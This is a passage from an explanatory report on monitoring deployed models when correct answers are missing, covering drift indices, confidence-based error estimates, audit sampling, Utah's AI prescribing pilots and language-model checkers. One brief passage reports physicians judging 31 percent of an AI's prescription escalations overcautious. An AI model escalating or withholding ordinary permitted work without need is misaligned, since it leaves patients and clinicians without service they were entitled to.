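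Banks have long checked for covariate drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into groups, called bins, such as income bands or types of claim, and compares each bin's share of the cases now with its share when the model was built. If *e* is a bin's old share and *a* is its new share, then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*),

where Σ means adding up the result for every bin. When a bin grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. The index is zero only if all the shares are the same as before.

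Suppose half the insurer's claims used to involve pipes and half involved something else, and the split is now 60 to 40. The pipe bin contributes 0.10 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, and the other bin contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, which gives a PSI of about 0.04. Du Pisanie and colleagues review the usual rules of thumb, by which a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. Solozobov reports that many financial firms issue an alert at 0.2.

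None of these limits is defined in terms of errors. The table shows three changes at the insurer, assuming the model is equally accurate on pipe claims and other claims.

| What changed | Share of pipe claims | PSI | Model errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cold month | 50% to 60% | 0.04 | 200 |
| A very cold winter | 50% to 80% | 0.42 | 200 |
| The insurer stops covering slow leaks | 50% to 50% | 0 | 400 |

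In the third row, customers send in the same mix of claims as before, including 200 a day for slow leaks. Nobody has told the claims team about the new policy terms, so the model keeps paying the slow-leak claims, which is now wrong every time. A PSI calculated on any other input, or on the model's scores, would also be zero, because neither the claims nor the way the model scores them has changed. In the second row, the PSI sets off the alarm even though the winter change is harmless.

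Solozobov's experiment had the same result on a larger scale. He took about 590,000 card transactions from a public fraud dataset, introduced artificial drift and hid the correct answers for 30 to 180 days. A combination of signals that didn't need the answers detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which the inputs stayed the same and only their relationship to fraud changed. A better test of the inputs wouldn't help, because there is no change in them to detect. This is a serious weakness in fraud detection, where criminals make their transactions resemble honest ones.

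Even as a measure of inputs, the population stability index (PSI) can mislead because, as Du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the usual limits ignore the number of cases. If a small branch sorts 100 claims into ten equal bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 and a value above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With 10,000 claims, the average from chance is below 0.001. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, which analysts can use to check whether chance could explain a given value.

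Small bins can also distort the index. A type of claim that grows from 0.1 to 2 percent of the total adds 0.057 to the index, more than the shift from 50/50 to 60/40. A bin that was empty at the start makes the index infinite. The same paper compares PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and makes an enquiry on every potential customer for an advertising campaign, they all appear riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. Two real changes can also offset each other. If one raises predicted risk and the other lowers it, the average stays level, and someone who watches only the average will conclude that the population is stable.

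### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A more ambitious method estimates the number of errors from the model's confidence scores, without anyone reviewing the claims. If the model is calibrated, 100 claims paid at a score of 0.74 should include about 26 errors. Adding up the chance of error across all decisions gives the expected total. For the insurer's 9,200 automatic decisions, an average confidence of 99 percent implies 92 errors. If the average falls to 98 percent next month, the estimate doubles to 184.

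Kivimäki and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, neither too high nor too low on average. They also calculate how far chance can move the true figure. If an error on one claim doesn't make an error on another more likely, the insurer's true count would fall between about 73 and 111 on 95 percent of days.

The same arithmetic can separate the two kinds of error. A claim that scores 0.74 and gets paid counts as 0.74 of a correct payment and 0.26 of a wrong one. Separating them matters because overall accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare, as bad claims are.

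All of this depends on the model staying calibrated when the data change. To test how often that holds, Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven standard types of model on artificial data in which 20 percent of cases were hard to predict. They adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy, then raised the share of hard cases in steps. At each step they drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases and compared the estimated accuracy with the true figure. Conditions were favourable because the relationship between inputs and answers never changed. The table shows results for two of the models on the more complicated of two problems.

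| Share of hard cases | XGBoost: true accuracy | Average error of estimate | Logistic regression: true accuracy | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.0% | 0.9 points | 80.1% | 1.4 points |
| 40% | 89.8% | 1.0 points | 65.8% | 13.6 points |
| 50% | 88.4% | 1.1 points | 59.4% | 19.8 points |
| 60% | 87.0% | 1.0 points | 51.8% | 26.8 points |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, suited the problem, and the estimate followed its decline closely. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary between the two answers, and this problem needed a curved one. By the last row, logistic regression's accuracy was little better than chance, while a monitor would have shown about 79 percent, almost unchanged from the start. Its owners would have had no warning at launch, because after adjustment its confidence on the original mix of cases differed from its accuracy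 by only 0.1 points, the smallest gap of the seven.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to fix this weakness by recalibrating the model for the data it now receives. They train a second model to tell old cases from new ones, give more weight to old cases that look new, and use the weighted cases to readjust the confidence scores.

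A simpler version applies the weights to the errors themselves. The insurer's model errs on 5 percent of claims with foreign-language invoices, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 1.7 percent of English claims. If the foreign-language share doubles to a fifth, each old foreign-language claim counts twice and each old English claim counts 0.89 times, so the estimated error rate rises from 2.0 to 2.3 percent.

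Białek and colleagues tested their method on US census data, using 959 combinations of dataset and model and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 cases. It gave better estimates than every rival method on all three performance measures they used. They also prove that, for measures such as accuracy, the estimate's error can't exceed the model's remaining calibration error on the new data. However, the insurer can't measure this calibration error without the correct answers it lacks.

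Rare answers need a separate confidence adjustment because models tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one, and a single adjustment for both can widen the gap between them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence for each answer separately. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly with medical and everyday images, their tool reduced the error in estimating model performance by 43 percent on real-world classification tasks compared with the best earlier methods. An insurer with 3 percent bad claims has a similar imbalance, but nobody seems to have tested the tool on claims.

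These improvements all assume that the correct answer for a given input hasn't changed. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) says the reweighting method may fail under concept drift or when inputs fall outside the range of the old data. The insurer has already had both problems. When it stopped covering slow leaks, the model's confidence stayed the same, so the estimate would remain at 200 errors while the true number was 400. There are also no old heat-pump claims to reweight. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on these estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, but real changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together.

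This kind of estimate is still more useful than a PSI because it is expressed in errors, which a manager can compare with costs. The insurer should treat a rise in estimated errors as a good reason to investigate, but a steady estimate is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Complaints, reversals and rework

The people affected by a decision often know that it is wrong long before the company does. Solozobov lists seven kinds of proxy, or indirect signal, that an organisation can watch while it waits for correct answers. They include signs from daily operations, changes in the model's scores, and disagreement between models. He tested three of them.

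Complaints can reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The insurer's model refuses 300 claims a day, 100 of them wrongly. Suppose 5 percent of refused customers appeal, the share Cigna expected for its PxDx refusals, and everyone who appeals a wrong refusal wins. Ignoring refusals that reviewers correct first, the insurer would lose about five appeals a day. If wrong refusals doubled, it would lose about ten. A rise of that size could be chance on a single day, but over 20 working days the total would rise from about 100 to about 200, far more than chance would explain.

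Complaints are nearly useless for detecting overpayments. Customers with slow leaks don't complain that the insurer shouldn't have paid them, so the extra 200 errors a day in the earlier example would produce no complaints. An insurer that relied on complaints would also hear mostly from customers with the time and confidence to argue. In NIST's report on monitoring deployed AI, Rao and colleagues mention that people may not report a fault if doing so is burdensome or if they don't know they can, and that automatic surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people.

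Reversals, decisions that a company later changes, are better evidence than complaints because somebody has looked at the case again. The insurer should count them as a share of all decisions of that kind, by the date of the original decision. Otherwise a backlog in the appeals team will look like an improvement in the model. Managers can also lower the count by making the appeal form longer. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this danger as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

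Rework, or doing a task again, is probably most useful for monitoring routing. When the routing model sends a question about a burst pipe to the car insurance team, somebody there forwards it within the hour, and the forwarding record provides the correct answer with almost no extra work. Claims leave similar traces, such as a reopened file or a second payment for the same damage. But there is no trace when a team answers messages meant for another team or when a customer gives up.

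### Decisions that distort their own evidence

A company's decisions also determine which correct answers it later sees, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can observe whether a defendant it released commits another crime, but not whether one it kept in jail would have. The paper also cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

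Fraud detection shows how this can make a failing system look successful. Suppose the insurer runs a separate fraud model on its 200,000 claims a month, and investigators examine only the claims it flags. Dishonest customers submit 600 inflated invoices and 400 staged leaks. Investigators find 480 of the inflated invoices but only 40 of the staged leaks, because the model is poor at detecting staged leaks. The insurer records all other claims as honest.

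It then retrains the model on these records, in which 360 of the 400 staged leaks are labeled as honest claims, so the new model flags even fewer staged leaks. Word spreads that staged leaks get paid, and six months later there are twice as many.

| Fraud per month | At the start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated invoices submitted | 600 | 600 |
| Inflated invoices found | 480 | 480 |
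| Staged leaks submitted | 400 | 800 |
| Staged leaks found | 40 | 20 |
| Total fraud in the records | 520 | 500 |
| Total fraud submitted | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Share of fraud caught | 52% | 36% |

The insurer's records show fraud falling by 4 percent when it has risen by 40 percent. They also show the model catching all fraud in both periods, because they include only fraud that the model flagged. More data of the same kind would not correct these errors and would make the insurer more confident in the wrong figures.

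The spread of staged leaks is an example of performative prediction, in which predictions change the thing they predict. Some predictions make themselves come true. A lender that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. A supermarket that predicts low bread sales bakes 60 loaves and sells 60, although 80 customers wanted one. Its forecast then appears exactly right, and the next forecast starts from the same low figure. The supermarket could notice the problem by recording when each branch sold out.

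*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the two problems together and gives a small example of how they interact. A decision-maker accepts only one of two types of applicant, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Each time it retrains on these results, the most extreme model available fits best, because the data contain no failures that would favor a less extreme one.

Lenders have tried to fill in the missing outcomes with reject inference, which uses the behaviour of similar people who got loans to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik, which found that the assumption behind this method holds only under narrow conditions. One reason the method may fail is that a lender may have rejected people because of something that never appears among approved applicants.

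Sometimes the records for approved and rejected applicants aren't comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's files give the amount that rejected applicants asked for, but the amount for approved loans may be lower because the credit department had reduced it. The two groups' credit scores also come in different forms. A model that compares the groups could treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference in risk.

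The fraud team could avoid this problem by also investigating a random sample of the claims that the model didn't flag. About one in 400 of these claims would be fraudulent at the start, so the team would need to check thousands to measure the missed fraud accurately. But finding even a handful of staged leaks among them would show that the records were wrong.

### What practitioners say they lack

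NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest recent account of how organisations handle these problems. For it, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from US federal agencies, one with 26 from outside government and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by subject, which produced six categories of monitoring. The insurer's examples in the last column are invented.

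| Category | Question it answers | What the insurer might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refusals that are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and the time from claim to decision |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether customers understand a refusal letter |
| Security | Can it resist attack and misuse? | Faked photographs of damage |
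| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether letters contain the required information |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether whole neighbourhoods go without repairs |

Drift and missing answers both belong to the first category. Participants described a lack of high-quality correct answers to test against, and had trouble recognising when a model had gone stale. Some asked whether anyone had established a baseline, the normal level of performance from which to measure a decline, and how large a deviation should trigger action. An organisation that can't answer these questions will struggle to use any of the methods above, because a PSI of 0.15 or an estimate of 260 errors is of little use unless someone has decided in advance how to respond.

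Other complaints were more about the organisation than the statistics. Records of a single decision can be scattered across several computer systems, and long-term tracking requires extra logging and patience. One participant was unsure what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly, and others asked who should do the monitoring. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving this job to a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, whose staff watch results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

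NIST's report collects opinions and doesn't test any method, so it can't establish how common each problem is or which tools work. It also concentrates on generative AI, although an insurer using an ordinary scoring model would recognise most of the problems it lists. The research literature doesn't settle these questions either. A review by Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes for monitoring, but fewer evaluations in realistic business settings or over long periods. The monitoring mechanisms in the review also rarely connected a warning to a person responsible for acting on it.

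### Too many alarms

Organisations that install monitors often get more warnings than they can use. Suppose the insurer tests 50 inputs for drift every working day, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. It will get about 625 false alarms a year. If the model deteriorates twice in that time, the staff will probably have stopped reading the alarms before the first decline. This alarm fatigue resembles the way reviewers stop paying attention when they rarely see an error.

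In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs developed control charts to deal with this problem in factories. They plot a measurement over time and separate ordinary variation from signs that something has changed. A typical chart raises an alarm only when the measurement is at least three standard deviations from its normal level. With that limit, the insurer's 50 daily tests would produce about 34 false alarms a year, which a small team could investigate.

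A stricter limit won't prevent alarms about real but harmless changes. With 10,000 claims a day, a rise in the share of pipe claims from 50 to 51.5 percent is a shift of three standard deviations, but it probably affects no one. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore propose measuring the size of a shift as well as its statistical significance.

The size of a shift in a model's inputs doesn't by itself show whether the shift matters. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared its own method with two standard tests of inputs, the population stability index (PSI) and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on eight public datasets. Both standard tests easily found shifts in the inputs, but they raised too many false alarms and failed to show when the model's performance fell. Solozobov warns that false alarms reduce trust and can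 lead companies to retrain a model that was working.

Daily checking can also cause false alarms. Most statistical tests assume that the analyst looks once, at a time chosen in advance, so someone who checks every day and stops at the first alarming result will eventually find one by chance. Solozobov recommends newer sequential methods, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a set limit however often the analyst looks, but he used fixed thresholds in his own experiment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also argues for treating drift checks as formal tests, and accepts that a test for concept drift needs correct answers, which take time and money to obtain.

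The insurer could reduce the noise by responding differently to different signals. If every invoice amount reads zero, there is almost certainly a fault, and a program can catch it within minutes and hold the affected claims. If the number of lost appeals doubles, a person should look into it that week. A moderate PSI on one of 50 inputs can wait for a monthly meeting, unless the estimated number of errors has also risen. The slow leaks would not change any of these signals, so the insurer would find them only if somebody checked some of the paid claims against the policy.

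## Estimating error rates from samples of finished decisions

After the insurer stopped covering slow leaks, its model kept paying about 200 of these claims a day with high confidence, so the system never escalated them. If auditors draw 50 of the 9,200 finished automatic decisions at random each day, they will see about one slow leak a day, and the chance of seeing none in three days is under 4 percent. Finding one may be enough, because whoever spots the mistake can search the records for the others.

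These 50 claims form an audit sample, a set of finished decisions that an organisation checks carefully to estimate the error rate of all its decisions. Random selection gives every automatic decision the same known chance of being checked, however confident the model was. The auditor should work from the original documents and the current policy, and decide the claim before seeing the model's answer. If each check takes half an hour and costs $18, 50 checks a day will need about three auditors and cost $900.

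### Why the review queue can't supply the figure

The insurer still needs audits even though reviewers read 800 claims a day, because the risk score picked those 800 as likely to be wrong. The true total is 200 errors a day across all 10,000 claims. Applying the review queue's error rate of 13.5 percent to every claim would give an estimate of 1,350, while counting only the 108 errors in the queue would treat the other 9,200 decisions as perfect.

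*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what can be concluded from partial checks without assuming anything about the unchecked cases. Even if reviewers found all 108 errors in the queue, the insurer's overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.1 percent, if every automatic decision were right, to 93.1 percent, if every one were wrong. Doubling the queue to 1,600 claims would still leave 84 percent of decisions unchecked.

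A pilot in Utah shows the distortion. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions, and in the first five months physicians checked all its recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians wanted more information before 9 percent of the renewals and thought 31 percent of the escalations were overcautious. Someone who saw only the escalated cases would conclude that physicians disagreed with the AI almost a third of the time. Weighting each group by its size gives an overall disagreement rate of about 15 percent (0.72 × 9 + 0.28 × 31). The escalated cases also contain no evidence about premature renewals, which are probably the more dangerous mistake.

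### What 300 checks can show

An audit that finds no errors still only puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 checks with no errors, the bound is 1 percent, which is equivalent to about 90 wrong decisions a day on the insurer's automated path.

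At the insurer's actual error rate, auditors who check 300 decisions will find about three errors. Finding three gives an estimate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.9 percent. These limits are the true error rates at which only 2.5 percent of samples would contain three or more errors (the lower limit) or three or fewer (the upper limit). A common shortcut, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −0.1 to 2.1 percent. An error rate can't be negative, so auditors who find only a few errors should use the exact method, which produced the first interval.

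| Random checks | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong automatic decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | about 20 to 265 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | about 45 to 170 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% | about 60 to 130 |

The total number of decisions has little effect on the precision of an estimated error rate. Checking 300 decisions gives nearly the same confidence interval whether the total is 9,200 or nine million. A rule such as "audit 1 percent of cases" therefore gives a small branch too few checks for a useful estimate and may give a large company more than it needs.

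Finding out whether the error rate has changed takes many more checks, because chance affects both the old estimate and the new one. To tell a rate of *p*₁ from a rate of *p*₂, the insurer needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

checks in each period. The 7.85 reflects a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 checks in each of the two periods. At 50 checks a day, each period lasts 46 working days and costs about $41,000. If the error rate doubles at the start of the second period, the system will make some 4,200 extra wrong decisions before the period ends.

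Larger changes show up sooner. If all the slow-leak payments go out automatically, the error rate on that path rises from 1.0 to 3.2 percent, and about 675 checks in each period are enough to detect the increase. The insurer also doesn't have to wait for statistical proof when the errors have an obvious common cause. Three wrongly paid slow leaks in one week justify searching the records, even though three errors are little evidence of the overall rate.

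### Checking more refusals and rare groups

Most of the insurer's automatic decisions are payments, so a simple random sample contains very few refusals, even though a wrong refusal does the customer the most harm. Suppose that 150 of the 9,200 decisions are refusals, 40 of them wrong, and that the other 52 errors are among the 9,050 payments. A sample of 300 decisions would include about five refusals.

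A stratified sample solves this problem. The insurer divides its decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. In a month of 20 working days it makes 3,000 automatic refusals and 181,000 automatic payments. Auditors check 500 of each and find 133 wrong refusals and three wrong payments. Dividing 136 errors by 1,000 checks would give an error rate of 13.6 percent, which is far too high because refusals make up half the sample but under 2 percent of the decisions.

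The insurer has to reweight the results. Each audited refusal represents six refusals, and each audited payment represents 362 payments. The estimated number of errors is therefore 133 × 6 + 3 × 362 = 1,884, or 1.0 percent of the month's decisions. In general, the estimate is

Σ πⱼ*p̂*ⱼ,

where πⱼ is a group's share of all decisions and *p̂*ⱼ is the error rate that auditors found in that group's sample. One more wrong payment in the sample would raise the monthly estimate by 362 errors, which shows how much it depends on a few payments.

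The best way to divide 1,000 checks depends on what the insurer wants to know.

| How the insurer divides the checks | Refusals | Payments | Margin of error, all automatic decisions | Margin of error, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 16 | about 984 | ±0.62 points | ±22 points |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | ±0.65 points | ±3.9 points |
| Neyman allocation | 88 | 912 | ±0.51 points | ±9.2 points |

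Neyman allocation assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate and the square root measures how much outcomes in the group vary. This produces the most precise overall estimate, but the insurer needs rough estimates of the error rates beforehand, perhaps from a small first audit. Checking an equal number of decisions from each group gives a slightly less precise overall estimate than a simple random sample, but a far more precise one for refusals. An insurer that cares about its customers might reasonably accept the small loss of overall precision to get the better estimate for refusals.

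Decisions can also be grouped by the model's confidence. Checking mainly low-confidence decisions would miss too many confident errors, but sampling at random from every confidence band and reweighting the results avoids that bias. Choi and colleagues note that the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated because they are used only to sort decisions into groups. They tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of exam questions, where 80.5 percent of the answers were right. With 200 answers checked, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when the checks were divided among the bands in proportion to their size. The typical error was 4.6 points when the checks were divided equally, because some bands contained very few answers.

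Small groups of customers need their own samples too. The insurer makes 920 automatic decisions a day on claims with foreign-language invoices, and 4.0 percent of them are wrong. A random sample of 300 automatic decisions includes about 30 of these claims, and there is a 29 percent chance that all 30 were decided correctly. If the insurer instead checked 300 decisions from this group, it would find about 12 errors and could estimate the group's error rate at between roughly 2 and 7 percent. An insurer can do this only for groups it can identify from its records.

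### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

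Accounts of that sample differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, puts the sample at 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be 3 percent. After 500 prescriptions without an error, it would be 0.6 percent. That would be useful evidence that the AI rarely makes common kinds of mistake, but very little evidence about rare kinds.

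| Reviews with no problem found | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of this result if the problem affects 1 patient in 1,000 | If it affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0% | 5% |

A severe reaction in one patient in 10,000 would therefore probably not appear in the first two stages. The third stage adds evidence slowly. According to ABC News, the company said the first two stages would last at least four and eight weeks respectively, which leaves about nine months for the third. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month during that time and physicians read a tenth of them, they would complete about 900 reviews. Following up every reported side effect is a better way to find rare harms, if patients report them and someone recognises the cause.

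These bounds also assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch 70 percent, the bound from 500 clean reviews rises to about 0.9 percent, because 3/*n* becomes 3/(*kn*), where *k* is the catch rate. The bounds apply only to patients like those in the sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's chief medical adviser hopes one day to treat patients as young as 13. The adult sample can't be used to estimate the error rate for those younger patients.

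ABC News reports that the AI in the pilot must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians, with no serious adverse events, and that the state must approve each move to the next stage in writing. If the state applied the 95 percent test to 100 cases, an AI whose prescriptions physicians rejected 7 percent of the time would still have a 29 percent chance of passing. The company has other evidence, including tests on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. It told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. An agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining disagreements were.

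Some disagreements between a reviewer and the AI may not be errors. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, reports that physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If only one physician reviews each case, an auditor can't separate the AI's mistakes from differences of opinion. Nolla Health plans to have two physicians independently review the prescriptions for each of the first 100 patients, which would allow the state to measure both kinds of disagreement.

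It also matters who counts the errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the Doctronic results came from the company's own physicians and a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share data with state-vetted outside auditors for statistical validation.

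### A second model as the checker

The insurer could have a language model check all 9,200 automatic decisions every day for much less than three auditors cost, but the share of decisions it flags can be far from the true error rate. If the true rate is 1.0 percent, 92 decisions are wrong. A model that catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of correct decisions will flag 83 of those errors and 182 correct decisions, for a total of 265, or 2.9 percent of all decisions.

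The insurer can correct for this if it knows how the checker performs. When *k* is the checker's catch rate and *h* the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags, the flagged share is *f* = *kp* + *h*(1 − *p*), so

*p* = (*f* − *h*) / (*k* − *h*).

Here that gives (2.9 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1.0 percent. But the result is very sensitive to *h*. If the checker flags 2.5 percent of correct decisions but the insurer assumes 2 percent, the corrected estimate rises to about 1.6 percent. The insurer needs human labels to measure *k* and *h*, possibly more than a direct audit would take.

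Choi and colleagues tested this trade-off by having eight models judge one another's exam answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and model. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed for a direct random audit of the same precision. The judge saved labels in only six of the 56 pairs. On a second exam, which included images, no judge saved any. The comparison also favoured the judges, because it left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test them on.

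High accuracy did not mean that a judge saved human labeling. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are right, a judge can score well on accuracy by accepting nearly all of them.

A checker that measures the error rate poorly may still be good at finding errors. Nearly a third of the 265 flagged decisions are wrong, compared with one in a hundred automatic decisions overall. Having reviewers read all 265 would cost $1,590 a day and, at a 70 percent catch rate, save about $11,600. The insurer would then have a second review queue, which would be as limited as the first for estimating the overall error rate.

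### Correcting the checker with a human audit

A method called prediction-powered inference combines the checker's results on all cases with a human audit of some of them. Choi and colleagues credit it to a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. The estimate is the checker's error rate on all cases plus the average difference between human and checker on the audited ones:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

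The first sum covers all *N* decisions, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the checker flags decision *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The second covers the *n* audited decisions, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the human auditor finds an error.

Suppose the checker flags 0.8 percent of the month's 184,000 automatic decisions. Auditors examine a random 1,000 and find 12 errors, or 1.2 percent, while the checker flags nine of the same 1,000, or 0.9 percent. The estimate is 0.8 + (1.2 − 0.9) = 1.1 percent. The checker flagged a slightly larger share of the audited decisions than of all decisions, so the sample probably had a slightly higher error rate than the whole month. The method therefore lowers the auditors' figure of 1.2 percent.

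Consistent mistakes by the checker don't bias the estimate, because they affect both of its terms and cancel out. They do affect its precision, which depends on how often the human reviewer and the checker disagree on individual claims.

| On the 1,000 audited claims | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors alone find 12 errors | 1.2% | ±0.67 points |
| The checker flags 7 of the 12, plus 2 correct decisions | 1.1% | ±0.52 points |
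| The checker flags 3 of the 12, plus 6 correct decisions | 1.1% | ±0.76 points |

In the second row, the insurer needs about 40 percent fewer human checks to reach the same precision when it uses the checker. In the third, adding the checker makes the estimate less precise than one from the audit alone. Newer versions of the method rely less on a checker that proves unhelpful, but Choi and colleagues note that working out how much to rely on it adds uncertainty when human labels are few. All of this works only if the audited claims are a random sample or the insurer reweights them to represent one.

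A better choice of cases to audit brings a modest further gain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that adjusts its choice of cases as results arrive and stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. The method needed 10.4 percent fewer human labels than choosing cases uniformly at random. Sending auditors the cases on which AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than random choice, probably because it neglects cases where the judges agree on a wrong answer.

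### Mistakes that the model and its checker share

A checker adds most when it fails on different cases from the model, and correlated errors between models make that less likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the problem with 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false statement. If the two accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

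*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The insurer receives 300 bad claims a day and its model accepts 100 of them, so *p*₁ is one third. If a checker accepted 20 percent of bad claims and its errors were independent of the model's, 20 of the 300 would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 37 would. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce that number to 31, while leaving the correlation at 0.3 and using a checker that accepted only 10 percent of bad claims would reduce it to 23.

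The measurements support paying for accuracy. Up to 37 percent of the statements that two models both accepted were false. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false statements. With another method of reading the models' internal states, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. An insurer that buys its checker from a different vendor may therefore gain little unless that checker is also more accurate.

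Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model that graded the same work.

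Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that detects some shared errors without human answers. It presents each model with a statement and its opposite, such as "the policy covers this damage" and "the policy does not cover this damage". If both models label both statements true, they share at least one error, because one of the statements must be false. In their illustration, two models both label the false statement true in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they label both statements true. The test detects those six but misses the other four, where both models label only the false statement true, because this looks the same as both models being right. The number of shared contradictions is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors, and a low number doesn't show that the models are accurate.

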